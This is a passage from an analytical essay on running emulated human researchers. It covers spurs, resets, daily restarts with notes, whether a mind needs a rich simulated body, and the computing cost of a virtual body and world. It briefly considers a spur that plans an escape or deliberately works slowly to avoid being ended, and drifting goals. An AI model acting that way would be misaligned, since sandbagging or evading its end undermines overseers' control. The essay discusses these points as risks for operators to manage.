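A spur also begins with the memories and mood of the emulation it was copied from. If an operator copied every spur from the original scan, each would remember going in for the scan, then discover that it was software, and might spend much of its short life coming to terms with that. A sensible operator would let one emulation settle in, perhaps for a few weeks, save it when it was rested and in good spirits, and copy every spur from that saved state. The surroundings would still have to be good enough for the first emulation while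 it settled in.

Short runs also raise the earlier worry about death. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, Hanson does not expect spurs (copies made for a short task) to resist being ended. The reviewer disagrees, because each spur would be a fully aware person with its own identity, but adds that a spur with only enough time and energy for its task would have little chance to plan an escape.

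A spur could cause trouble without escaping, by working slowly or badly. If it ends when it delivers its answer, it has a reason not to deliver one. An operator could remove that incentive by fixing the length of the run in advance, or by letting spurs retire, which takes more computing. How calmly a spur works probably also depends on whether it sees its ending as death or as forgetting an afternoon, and people might differ greatly on this. The operator could ask candidates for their view before the scan, but the copy may come to see it differently.

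### Going back to an earlier state

An operator who relied on resets could run the researcher for longer. A reset would completely remove a depression and every memory of it, which no treatment for a living person can do.

Restoring an earlier version would also erase any work the researcher hadn't written down. If nothing else changed, the problem would probably return. If a researcher becomes depressed after eight months in a plain virtual room, and the operator restores the version from month six, that version is two months away from the same depression. The operator can repeat the reset indefinitely and get two months of work each time, but the restored researcher will always have already spent six months in the room. It would be better to go back further and change the room, the companions or the task.

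Restoring the right version also depends on noticing the problem. Depression may be obvious to anyone who talks to the researcher, but value drift can look like ordinary learning. If an operator saved a copy every month and discovered in December that the researcher's priorities had begun to shift in July, the operator would have to re-examine five months of conclusions.

Copying makes it possible to test settings before relying on them. An operator could start two copies of the same researcher in different rooms and compare them after a year. This would be a cleaner experiment than any study of living people, but it would harm the copy in the worse room. At the Foresight workshop, the philosopher Robert Long called emulations an easy case for moral concern because they are similar enough to humans that we can consider them conscious.

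### A year's work in one-day runs

A third possibility is to restart the researcher every morning. In a discussion of AI systems that imitate humans, one commenter described a "groundhog day" arrangement in which the researcher repeatedly wakes at the same moment, with a written record of all their previous work but no memory of it. The purpose was to avoid predicting the researcher far into a future that might contain a hostile AI. It would also stop boredom and loneliness from building up.

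The nearest test with living people used much shorter turns. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes an experiment that the research organisation Ought ran from September to November 2018. Programmers worked on mathematical puzzles for ten minutes each, then passed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the puzzle. The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

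That result is less bad than it looks, because many puzzles didn't get enough time. Forty-eight hours allowed 288 turns, or about seven per puzzle, and one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans say that they didn't rigorously compare the results with solo work and that practised players might do better.

The longest relay involved 41 people and nearly seven hours of work in all. It failed at least partly because of a mistake in a single line of code, which nobody found in the ten minutes each had. One participant remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading them sometimes took a whole turn. This participant made the most progress when the notes described a self-contained task, such as finding a fast way to test whether a number is prime.

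An emulated researcher would have big advantages over these volunteers. Its ten-hour day is sixty times as long as a relay turn, and the person reading the notes has the same training, habits and private shorthand as the person who wrote them. But reading the notes would still become a problem over a year.

An emulated researcher might try to prove a theorem about when one AI can safely check another's work, in a project planned for 250 ten-hour working days. Every evening the researcher spends an hour writing 1,000 words of notes, and every morning the restored researcher carefully reads all the notes so far at 100 words a minute. By day 10, this reading takes an hour and a half. On day 55 it takes nine hours, which together with the hour of writing fills the whole day, and the project stops.

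The researcher therefore has to keep a fixed-length summary and leave the rest in an archive. A 10,000-word summary takes 100 minutes to read. That reading and the evening's writing leave seven hours and twenty minutes a day for new work, or about 1,830 hours over the year instead of 2,500, so the daily restart takes up about 27% of the working time. These reading speeds and note lengths are assumptions, but any similar figures lead to the same choice between a summary that keeps growing and one that leaves things out.

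By the end of the year, the summary contains 4% of what the researcher wrote. It would include the current version of the proof, the definitions, the approaches that failed and the next thing to try. The rest is in the archive, but the researcher will look for something there only if they suspect it exists.

Researchers don't write down everything they learn. Suppose that on day 40 a researcher spends three hours on a lemma, a smaller result that the main proof needs, and finds that it fails when two AI systems check each other. The researcher records this in one line, which leaves out the feel for the problem gained in those three hours and a half-formed suspicion that another lemma has the same weakness. Someone who remembered day 40 might recognise the pattern on day 90, but the restored researcher has only the one-line note.

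The researcher also loses any new skill with each restart, so on day 250 they are no better at this kind of mathematics than on day 1. If the proof needs a field that takes three months to learn, no one-day run can complete it, however good the notes are. The operator could let one version study for three months and then restart from there, but that version would have lived in the virtual office for three months.

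A compromise would be for the researcher to keep memories of only some days. If they kept one day in five, a 250-day project would add only 50 days to their remembered life. They would learn more slowly than someone who remembered everything but would have less time to become unhappy, and nobody knows which effect would matter more.

Notes can also bring back some of the harm that the restart was meant to remove. A researcher restarted each morning may be discouraged every time by reading that 200 days of effort have failed. Explanations can mislead as well. In the discussion below the relay post, Goldhaber mentioned a study in which people passed on limited advice about how to use a tool. When they passed on their theories of how it worked, the next person sometimes did worse, perhaps because the theory discouraged experimenting.

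Goals may drift in the notes even if the brain starts from the same state every day, because each version reads the priorities set by the last one, adjusts them slightly and passes them on. Leake worried about something similar, that strange ideas might spread through the chain of weeks and take it over, but answered only that it seemed unlikely. Drift in notes is easier to catch than drift in a brain, because an outsider can compare the summary from day 200 with the one from day 1. The outsider would also have different blind spots, and so might catch an error that the researcher tends to overlook and that could otherwise survive all 250 mornings.

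## The case that a human mind needs a rich body and world

Some neuroscientists and philosophers argue that a human brain stays normal only while it exchanges signals with a working body in a varied world. If they are right, an emulation with a crude body in a dull room might stop thinking like the original person, either gradually or within days. Hanson and most of the alignment writers, by contrast, treat the body and its surroundings as fairly easy for engineers to supply.

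Sandberg and Bostrom partly agree. They think an emulation can run for a short time without all its original senses or a natural-feeling body. They consider a body and communication important over longer periods, citing a 1966 study suggesting that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. Their doubts about life in a merely adequate world also concern the long run.

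The neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev (2025) argues in *Uploading the human mind to a computer* that an uploaded brain would need all the inputs it always had, including its heart rate and the cues that set its daily rhythm. Sensory deprivation is a recognised form of torture, and people who have trouble sensing thirst, hunger or pain often have mental health problems. Rahnev concludes that even minor distortions in the simulation could have serious mental consequences. These might include losing the sense of having a body, or dissociation, in which people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings.

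There is little evidence that minor distortions harm mental health. Total darkness is a severe loss, and the link between poor body sensing and mental illness doesn't show which causes the other. Sandberg and Bostrom also point out that people overlook fairly large errors in the sizes of objects they see. But people may tolerate a heartbeat that is slightly wrong all day much less well.

### What a brain in a vat would need

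The most detailed argument for a rich body comes from a thought experiment. Surgeons remove a brain, keep it alive in a vat of nutrients, and connect its nerves to a supercomputer that sends it the same signals the body did. Philosophers often assume that the brain's experience would continue unchanged. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) ask in *Embodiment or Envatment?* what the equipment would have to do.

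A vat would need more than a pump with a steady flow to keep a brain alive. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, blood flow to that part rises within moments, so the vat would need to deliver extra oxygen and glucose to the right tissue at the right time. A living brain also controls its own fuel supply through the body. It triggers the release of adrenaline and cortisol, which raise blood glucose, and the cortisol then acts on the brain to regulate further release. No outside technician could manage all this by sending instructions, because what the brain needs at any instant depends on what it is doing.

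The brain and the equipment therefore have to regulate each other. Cosmelli and Thompson connect this regulation with the feeling of being someone. They draw on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who proposes that the brainstem and several other areas continuously map the body's internal state, and that this map anchors the rest of conscious experience. Another neuroscientist, Jaak Panksepp, gives a larger role to movement and to one region of the midbrain, but he also bases the sense of self on the regulation of the body. If either is right, losing normal bodily signals would disrupt a brain's sense of self as well as its physical comfort.

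The vat must also supply a world. For sight alone, a device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in the right pattern, and change the pattern each time the brain moved its eyes, without disrupting the life support. Movement is difficult too, because a muscle's response depends on more than the nerve signal it receives. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, the feeding muscles respond slowly, in ways that depend on their recent activity, and effective feeding comes from nerves and muscles working together. Cosmelli and Thompson infer that the brain needs real equipment that it can move and sense, and that a computer feeding signals into the nerves would probably not be enough.

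By this point the vat maintains itself, responds to the brain, moves under the brain's control and senses the results. Cosmelli and Thompson call it a "surrogate body". Their null hypothesis is that a brain needs at least this much to work normally, so anyone who thinks it could do so with less should have to show it. They also suggest that the physical basis of consciousness is a whole living system, of which the brain is a part.

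### Replacing life support with code

Much of the first step disappears when the brain is software. A simulated neuron can't run out of oxygen unless a programmer has made its behaviour depend on oxygen, and it produces no waste. Body chemistry still affects thinking, though. If real neurons behave differently when cortisol is high, the brain model needs a cortisol value, and something has to set it.

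The need for two-way signals carries over to emulations much better. A scan copies the brain areas that monitor the heart, lungs and gut, and in the emulation those areas would still send commands and depend on the replies. Software can provide the replies, but they have to reflect what the brain has just done.

Some of the evidence is about growing animals. Muscle twitches during sleep, for example, help organise the spinal reflexes that control movement. This matters less for an emulated scientist, who starts with an adult's wiring. But that wiring suits one particular body, so a generic body might feel foreign for a while.

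The requirement that simulated signals exactly match a real body's doesn't apply to emulated researchers. Damasio suspected that a brain with simulated bodily inputs would have "some mind", but he doubted that engineers could make those inputs match a real body's. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objected that identical inputs should produce a normal mind, and that the thought experiment fails if the inputs can't be identical. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (Thompson and Cosmelli, 2012) answers that most inputs result from the brain's own unpredictable activity, so nobody could match them precisely. The paper leaves open whether a looser match would be enough for consciousness.

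An emulation would need bodily signals that stay within a normal range and respond to its actions in roughly the normal way. They need not match the original body's signals exactly, since the signals from a living person's heart and stomach vary from day to day and people stay sane. A body simulation can calculate the signals as it runs, much as a video game draws whatever the player turns to look at, so nobody has to prepare a response to every possible movement.

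Thompson and Cosmelli nevertheless want the brain to have "real (synthetic, not virtual)" senses and limbs. They compare a disembodied brain that goes through all the right states to a disembodied stomach that does the same without digesting anything. If the comparison also holds for software, an emulation might have no experience at all. This objection would apply to emulation in general, so a better virtual office wouldn't answer it.

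A robot body might satisfy Thompson and Cosmelli, who require only that the body be organised like a human one, whatever it is made of. But a robot would be of little use to a researcher running at a thousand times normal speed, because its arms would hardly seem to move.

### What a virtual body has to supply

In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg described what an emulation's virtual body would need in practice. Eye movement is one of his first requirements. People see by moving their eyes rapidly from one point to another, so projecting patterns onto the brain's visual areas would not reproduce normal sight. Touch needs fine detail wherever the emulation handles something, because people identify objects partly by how they vibrate. The body also needs momentum, because Sandberg thinks the emulation's limbs would probably move too fast to control without it.

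Some bodily sensations are part of emotion. Sandberg points out that a fluttering stomach signals nervousness to parts of the mind that haven't registered it. Fear would feel different without that sensation, though he adds that this might sometimes be an improvement. Facial expressions may also affect emotion. In a 1988 experiment, people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile, responded more happily than people who held it between their lips. Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results, so it is a weak reason to spend computing power on detailed facial muscles.

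An emulated researcher might also need to be able to gesture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, which covers the disputed view that the body takes part in thinking, gives the example that gesturing helps people to process language as well as to communicate. A researcher who explains proofs with their hands might therefore reason a little worse if they couldn't gesture.

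Hormones and other body chemicals affect mood, appetite and memory. Most of them change over seconds or minutes and in fairly simple ways, so Sandberg expects them to be easy to simulate compared with the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that human metabolism involves roughly 2,000 to 2,500 chemicals. Sandberg says it is harder to find out what makes the body produce more or less of each one. Gut bacteria may also influence mood, and he would want experiments before leaving them out of the simulation.

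In his view, an emulation also doesn't need a spleen, growing fingernails, every strand of hair or an accurate model of every inch of intestine. He suspects a body far less detailed than the brain would be good enough.

A further claim is that signals from breathing, heartbeat, hunger and sleep keep a person's mood and attention steady. This is plausible because signals from the organs reach the brainstem, which helps set how alert the rest of the brain is. How much an emulation would suffer without these signals is unknown, and some are easier to provide than others. Sleepiness comes partly from adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain, so a good brain model might produce it without a body. The daily rhythm depends heavily on light, which an operator could supply by brightening and dimming a virtual window. Heartbeat, breathing and hunger need at least a simple body.

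### How people adapt to losing bodily sensation

A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* said that an upload would stay sane only with the illusion of a body and a stimulating, comprehensible environment. Another called this an overstatement, because people whose injuries leave them unable to move or feel most of their bodies are unhappy about it but remain sane and able to communicate. A commenter on *Uploads are impossible* similarly said that people who become quadriplegic remain recognisably themselves, both to their families and to themselves, especially after the initial shock.

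This is good evidence against the idea that every missing sensation threatens the mind. It also indirectly suggests that an emulation could adapt to a body that was numb or hard to move. If the operator copied the emulation after it had adapted, the copies would not have to adapt again.

But a person with a spinal injury still sees, hears, tastes and feels their face. The vagus nerve, which runs outside the spinal cord, still carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut, and hormones still reach the brain through the blood. The person also still lives in the physical world, usually with other people. An emulation with text-only experience would lose all of this. The first commenter made a similar point in reply, adding that few people have almost no sensory contact with the world and that nobody is sure what life is like for them.

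The brain can also produce some sense of a body on its own. Thompson and Cosmelli quote the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who notes that bodily experience can continue after the body is damaged, as in phantom limb pain. An emulation without simulated legs might therefore still feel that it had legs, but those legs might hurt, and the emulation would have no way to move them.

### Holding the signals constant

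An operator might avoid simulating most of the body by giving the brain model a fixed, normal value for each missing signal. The emulation would always have the blood chemistry of a healthy person who had slept and eaten well. This might prevent the numbness that setting those signals to zero could cause.

Fixing a bodily signal at a constant value should work well for some signals, because a healthy body already holds them nearly constant. *Uploads are impossible*, which argues against uploading, gives an example. If a room warms by one degree, little happens to the person in it, because the body keeps its core temperature steady. If the core itself warms by one degree, the person probably has a fever and thinks less clearly. A line of code that fixes the core temperature at 37°C would do the body's job perfectly. The same should be true of blood salinity, and of oxygen for someone sitting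 at a desk.

Other signals are normal only if they change. A heartbeat is a rhythm, so the operator would at least have to replay a recorded one. Hunger rises and falls over the day. Wolven (2018), a science fiction writer who describes himself as a layman, argues in *To WBE or Not To WBE* that hunger affects far more than eating, including how people plan their time and spend it with others. An emulation that always felt as if it had just had lunch might work through the day without wanting a break or a meal with colleagues. Sandberg says only that permanently ideal levels of glucose and oxygen "might feel different".

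A fixed value works worst for anything the brain controls. If an emulation tries to bend its fingers and the signals from its hand don't change, it will feel paralysed, however comfortable the fixed position is. The effect of a fixed heartbeat is less clear. Suppose a researcher finds a serious error in a year's work. Their brain signals the heart to speed up, but the replayed heartbeat continues at 65 beats a minute. The mismatch might disturb or calm them. Some musicians take beta blockers, drugs that stop the heart from racing, before they perform, and many heart patients take them for years. That suggests people can tolerate this mismatch, although the drugs only weaken the heart's response and leave the rest of the body working.

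The operator could also restore the missing link from brain to heart with very little code. If the brain model's alarm signal ranges from 0 to 1, the software could set the pulse to 65 plus 45 times that signal, so that it reaches 110 beats per minute at maximum alarm. This simulated heart is crude, but unlike a recording, it responds to the brain.

### How detailed the body has to be

Cosmelli and Thompson's argument is strongest against a brain with no body at all. It gives an operator good reason to simulate something that moves, senses and responds to the brain, but it doesn't show whether the one-line heart would be enough or whether the emulation needs a model of each valve. In their later paper, they say that the surrogate body must be "sufficiently like ours in its functional organization", but not how alike it must be. Stapleton, in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*,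 holds that at least some details of human physiology matter fundamentally to thinking. If she is right, it would be risky to leave details out before anyone knows which ones matter.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that brain emulation will achieve all that its supporters hope, but in *Everything and More* he argues that the need for a body restricts only the environment in which an emulation runs. Anyone who could copy an entire brain should find it much easier to add senses, movements and a few objects to interact with. This is a persuasive argument that engineers could provide a body and world, but it doesn't follow that they would know when the result was good enough, or that an operator would pay for it.

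Wolven doubts that it would be so easy. He compares the brain to a thermostat, which needs only three rules: turn the heat on below 70 degrees Fahrenheit, turn it off above 76, and otherwise do nothing. Running a simulated thermostat also requires simulating the temperature. A simple rule that raises the temperature when the heat is on and lowers it when the heat is off produces only a monotonous cycle. Reproducing the temperature of a real house in Alaska from second to second would be a huge task, and a human body is far more complicated than a house.

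The comparison also supports the other side, since the thermostat works well on the monotonous cycle of artificial temperatures, and a brain might work just as well with a simplified heart and stomach. Unlike a thermostat, however, a brain learns, so a year with an artificial body might change a person. Testing a simplified body for an afternoon would therefore not be enough.

Some people hope to find the right settings by trial and error. Wolven compares this to repairing a corrupted file by changing bits without knowing what the file should contain. Unlike a file, an emulated researcher could report that their hands felt wrong or that they missed being hungry. Sandberg expects new emulations to spend much time adjusting their bodies, and he imagines one restoring the rise in glucose after virtual meals because it went better with the simulated alcohol. But a researcher might not notice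 becoming slightly colder towards other people over a year, so the operator would need someone who had known them before the scan to look for that.

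## How much of the computing bill the body and surroundings would take

Hanson suggested that an employer might spend 0.1% of a brain's computing cost on its surroundings. What that would buy depends mostly on how much computing the brain needs. Estimates for the brain differ by a factor of a million billion, while estimates for a body and world at a given standard of realism differ by a factor of two or three.

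These estimates are in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. One TFLOPS is a trillion of them, or 10^12.

### The 2008 estimate

Sandberg and Bostrom worked through the body and the senses one at a time, assuming an emulation that runs at normal speed.

Their estimate for the body is about 100 TFLOPS. It comes from a 2005 simulation of 30 muscles in the upper limb, with their tendons and connective tissue, which took one processor 240 seconds per frame. A whole body has about 600 muscles, so they multiplied by twenty. At 25 frames a second, the result is 120 TFLOPS if the processor did a billion operations a second and 360 if it did three billion, so the estimate is rough. It is also for a very detailed body. A simpler model with 200 rigid bones and more than 300 ways to move ran on an ordinary workstation of the time, so it probably needed thousands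 of times less computing.

Vision needs the most computing power. The roadmap cites a 2006 estimate that photorealistic images, updated 30 times a second, would take 518 to 1,037 TFLOPS. The estimate is for a method that traces many random light paths as they bounce around a scene.

Simulating sound by solving the equations for vibrating air takes up to 16 TFLOPS for a room two metres on each side. The computation grows with the volume of air, so a 50-cubic-metre office would take 100 TFLOPS and a 5,000-cubic-metre lecture hall 10,000. In practice a designer would trace the paths of sounds instead, as games do, which takes far less computation. Balance needs almost none, because it depends only on gravity and fluid movement in the inner ear. Smell should also be fairly simple, since people sense odours slowly and locate them poorly. Taste might need a detailed model of the food in the mouth,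 because texture is part of how food tastes. Sandberg and Bostrom give no figures for smell, taste or touch.

The estimates for the body, vision and sound add up to between 634 and 1,153 TFLOPS. But the roadmap says that a convincing environment for all the senses would probably take "several hundred" TFLOPS, which the vision estimate alone can exceed. Sandberg and Bostrom thought vision could take less computing, because the 2006 estimate assumed complete pictures, while an eye sees sharply only at the centre of its view. Better methods for calculating light would also reduce the computing needed.

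A reasonable reading of "several hundred" is 500 TFLOPS, or 5×10^14 FLOPS, for the body and the world together. If the true figure is twice that, the conclusions below hardly change.

### The share at each level of brain detail

The roadmap's estimates for the brain depend on how much biology the model has to include.

| What the brain model follows | Brain (FLOPS) | Body and world as a share of the total | What 0.1% of the brain's cost buys |
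|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of about 1,000 neurons | 10^15 | 33% | 1 TFLOPS, or 1/500 of the convincing world |
| Individual neurons that fire | 10^18 | 0.05% | 1,000 TFLOPS, or twice the convincing world |
| Electrical activity along each neuron's branches | 10^22 | 0.000005% | 20,000 convincing worlds |
| The same, with about 100 chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 0.000000005% | 20 million convincing worlds |

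In the top row, Hanson's 0.1% provides somewhat less computing than a games console had in 2013, which leaves nothing for a detailed body. In the second row, it covers everything in the 2008 estimate with half left over. A convincing world takes less than 0.1% of the brain's computing if the brain needs more than 5×10^17 FLOPS.

The top row is the least likely of the four. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, people at the workshop behind the roadmap considered the other three levels the most plausible. A model that averages over a thousand neurons would probably lose many of the individual connections that hold a person's memories, so it might not count as an emulation of that person.

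The second row's figure may also be too low. Multiplying the roadmap's entries for that row (10^15 connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 updates a second) gives 10^19 rather than 10^18, which would make the world's share ten times smaller.

### Why a perfect world could cost more than the brain

Hanson concedes that a simulated place might take many times as much computing as the brain. His conclusion is seemingly the opposite of the roadmap's because he has a much stricter standard in mind. His simulated place has to withstand investigation, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's only has to fool the senses of someone living in it.

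To simulate a cup of coffee well enough to fool the senses, the software can play a plausible swirl when the researcher pours in the milk. But a suspicious researcher might film a hundred pours and check the swirls against the physics of fluids. To pass that test, the software might divide the coffee into cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide, or 250 million cubes for a 250-millilitre cup. Assuming 1,000 operations per cube per update and 1,000 updates a second, the cup alone takes 2.5×10^14 FLOPS, half as much as the 2008 estimate for the body and the entire world. Treating all the air in a 50-cubic-metre office the same way takes 5×10^19 FLOPS. That is fifty times the computing for a brain at 10^18 FLOPS, but only 0.5% of that for one at 10^22, so even Hanson's statement depends on how much detail the brain needs.

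Software could reduce this computation by working out fine detail only where someone is looking closely. It would then have to store what it had shown, so that the researcher found the same scratches on the desk the next day.

An emulated researcher working on a proof has little reason to test whether the objects in its virtual office behave like real ones. A simulation accurate enough to pass such tests would matter if the operator wanted to hide from the emulation that its surroundings were simulated, or if the research involved physical experiments.

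### Matching a brain is different from emulating one

The number 10^15 also appears in discussions of AI, with a different meaning. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He thought 10^15 FLOPS was more likely than not to be enough.

Carlsmith's figure is for a machine that only has to match a researcher's abilities. Such a machine could use any method that worked, and it would need no body or office. An emulation has to reproduce the internal workings of one person's brain, including the inefficient parts, so it may need far more computing. Using Carlsmith's figure for an emulation would put the body and world at a third of the total computing, which may be too high.

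### What recent brain simulations use

Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They estimated the computing power needed for two fairly simple kinds of model. One uses neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five compartments and follows the flow of ions through its membrane. They think a human brain modelled either way would need a very large cluster, but one that today's biggest could match. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOPS at the low numerical precision common in AI. If a brain needed 10^20 FLOPS, the body and world would add 0.0005%.

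Both models leave out the lasting changes in synapses that form new memories. A researcher has to learn, so a usable emulation would need more computing than these estimates, and the virtual world would take a smaller share of the total.

The largest brain simulations already have about as many neurons as a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, sustaining 2.4×10^16 FLOPS. They don't report how much brain time they simulated, so the simulation's speed is unknown. If it ran no faster than a living brain, a convincing body and world running at the same speed would have added at most about 2% to the computation.

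Counting operations probably overstates even that share. Each node has a theoretical speed of about 120 TFLOPS, so the simulation used only 1.1% of the machine's theoretical total. Much of the difficulty is in fetching data from memory and passing huge numbers of small messages between nodes. The messages averaged 357 bytes, while the network works best with packets of several thousand. Graphics usually runs closer to a chip's theoretical speed. If the body and world ran at a tenth of that speed, they would occupy about 41 of the 18,432 nodes, or 0.2%.

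CerebroSim can also use less memory than a real emulation would, by recreating synapses from random numbers whenever it needs them. That works for a statistical model of a brain, but a particular person's synapses aren't random, so an emulation would have to store them all.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of similar size, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, that used 14,012 graphics chips and ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain. Even if its speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, it would need more than 900,000 of them to match a living brain's speed. Ten more chips for the body and world would add about 0.001% to that number.

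### Graphics hardware and generated worlds

Graphics has improved a great deal since 2006. By the figures above, one H100 can in theory do about 1,000 TFLOPS, twice the 2008 estimate for a body and world. This comparison overstates the chip's practical performance, because the 1,000 TFLOPS figure is for low-precision arithmetic and real programs don't reach full speed.

Games now calculate only a small part of the picture in the traditional way. NVIDIA's *DLSS 5 3D-Guided Neural Rendering* says the previous version of its software can use AI to fill in 23 of every 24 pixels. The new version also uses AI to make lighting and materials look more realistic. TweakTown's *NVIDIA announces DLSS 5* (2026) reports that an early demonstration ran on two high-end graphics cards and that the company planned for the released version to run on one. Each of those cards does roughly 100 TFLOPS of ordinary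 graphics arithmetic, plus much more at low precision. The article also describes some of the results as jarring, like a face that is almost but not quite human. Hanson's critic similarly complained about palaces that look subtly wrong.

AI can also generate a whole world as someone moves through it. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) describes a model that does this at interactive speed on a single H100. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) presents a system that produces 24 frames a second at 1280 by 720 pixels, with sound, for as long as the user likes. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announces a Google DeepMind system that adds sound, more advanced physics and natural human movement.

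These systems would greatly reduce the work of designing a virtual office, but the worlds they generate are not yet good places to live. The earlier Genie 3 stayed consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and details can still drift in the new version. For example, a visitor might turn a corner in a castle and come back to find an extra tower. A researcher who stayed for a year might see the books on their shelves change, and would have nothing to touch, smell or taste.

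Generated worlds could also take a lot of computing if engineers built them carelessly. World Labs calculates that a straightforward design for 4K video at 60 frames a second would have to produce more than 100,000 tokens, or small pieces of data, every second. To keep the world consistent for an hour or more, the model would have to refer back to over 100 million earlier tokens.

The computing needed to compare each new token with earlier ones is easy to underestimate. Suppose the model has 12 billion parameters, arranged in 40 layers that are each 5,000 numbers wide, and processes 100,000 tokens per second. It needs about two operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 2.4×10^15 FLOPS. It also compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes about four operations per number per layer. With 100 million earlier tokens, that is 4 × 5,000 × 40 × 100 million operations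 per new token, or 8×10^18 FLOPS in all. The scenery would then take eight times as much computing as a brain emulated at 10^18 FLOPS.

World Labs avoids this by recording the position from which each frame was seen and using only frames from nearby. A conventional game engine avoids it too, because it stores where every object is. For an office that someone has to live in, it probably makes sense to have an engine keep track of the furniture and AI improve how it looks. NVIDIA's new software works roughly this way, because players won't accept a face or a room that changes at random.

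### What would change the ratio

The body and surroundings are most likely to take a large share of the computation if brain software becomes more efficient. Most brain simulations update everything at fixed intervals, typically every tenth of a millisecond. With 100 trillion synapses and one operation per update, that takes 10^18 FLOPS. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. If each neuron fires once a second and each signal takes ten operations to process, the brain needs only 10^15 FLOPS, and the body and surroundings again take a third of the total. If neurons fire ten times a second, the brain needs 10^16 FLOPS and the body and surroundings take about 5%.

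Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven methods to cut the total by a few orders of magnitude, because synapses account for most of the computation. The saving is smaller when many neurons fire at once, and the method doesn't suit detailed neurons whose internal state changes continuously. Sandberg and Bostrom, however, thought signals in a densely connected network would arrive so often that the two methods would take about equally long. Learning would add more work at each synapse. A brain at 10^15 that follows individual neurons is therefore possible, but only if quite simple neurons turn out to be enough.

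The software could instead save computation on the surroundings by drawing sharply only what the emulation is looking at. People can distinguish about 60 pixels per degree at the centre of their vision, and they see a field roughly 200 degrees wide and 130 high. Drawing all of it at full sharpness would take 94 million pixels per eye. Drawing the central five degrees sharply and the rest at a tenth of that sharpness would take about one million. Virtual reality headsets need cameras to follow the eyes, but the body simulation already computes exactly where an emulation's eyes are pointing.

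The 2008 vision estimate would not necessarily fall ninetyfold, because the operator's saving depends on the picture size behind that estimate. A high-definition screen has about two million pixels, as many as two eyes need at one million each.

Emulations in the same room could also share some of the computation, provided they all run at the same speed. The software would calculate the furniture's positions and the lighting once for everyone, but each researcher would still need their own body and view. Suppose that, of the 500 TFLOPS, 100 go on the body, 100 on the personal view and 300 on the room. Ten colleagues would then need 230 TFLOPS each. For a brain at 10^15 FLOPS, this would cut the virtual world's share of total computing from 33% to 19%, and adding more people could not reduce it below about 17%.

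Separate rooms save much less computing, even if the people in them are copies of one researcher. When one copy looks out of the window and another looks at the screen, the software has to draw a different picture for each. The copies can still share the stored design of the building.

### Faster and slower emulations

Speeding an emulation up leaves the ratio the same, but the work becomes harder to do on time.

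At a thousand times normal speed, touch needs a million updates a second instead of a thousand, so the software has one microsecond for each. Feng and colleagues measured a delay of 1.07 microseconds for a single step across LineShine's network, so a message between neighbouring nodes would arrive too late for the next update. The software would have to calculate the contact between a hand and an object on one node, and probably on one chip.

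The connection between body and brain allows more delay. A signal takes roughly 15 milliseconds to travel from a living person's fingertip to the brain, so even at a thousand times normal speed the computers would have about 15 microseconds to deliver it. Feng and colleagues already use similar delays inside the brain to send signals to other nodes before those nodes have to use them.

Generated worlds would be harder to speed up. At 24 frames a second, a thousandfold speed-up leaves 42 microseconds per frame. If engineers split the 40-layer model described above across many nodes that had to exchange results once per layer, network delays alone would take 43 microseconds. A conventional game engine has fewer steps that must run in sequence, so it would probably suit fast emulations better.

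The brain model has less time for each update than any of these, since its 10,000 updates a second become ten million. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a hardware design that has already run a model of a small patch of cortex at 20 times real time. At human scale, the simulation on 14,012 chips was still far slower than real time. An operator who could run the brain model fast enough could probably do the same for the body.

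Slowing an emulation down does change the ratio. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that an emulation running at half speed needs half as much computing but just as much memory to hold its brain. At very low speeds, most of the bill is for memory. In the roadmap, a brain needs 50 terabytes of memory if the model follows groups of neurons and 8,000 if it follows individual ones. A large game world takes perhaps a tenth of a terabyte. Even with the cheapest brain model, the virtual world's share of the bill would fall from a third towards 0.2% as the emulation slowed.

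### Building the sensory interface

None of these figures includes the work of connecting the brain to its body and world. For sight alone, engineers have to supply the right signals to about a million nerve fibres per eye.

Some of the tools already exist. Zanichelli and colleagues point to free software for simulating muscles and skeletons, and to fast physics engines developed for robotics. They also note that the brain lays out touch and movement in orderly maps, which should help engineers find the right connections. Cochlear implants are also somewhat encouraging. They replace thousands of sensory cells with at most about two dozen electrodes, and many people learn to understand speech through them, though they still have their other senses while they learn.

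Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what the whole interface would cost. If 500 specialists worked on it for three years at $200,000 a year each, the labor would cost $300 million. Much of the work would carry over to other scanned people, although engineers would have to adjust the connections for each new brain. Further copies of the same person would need no adjustment.

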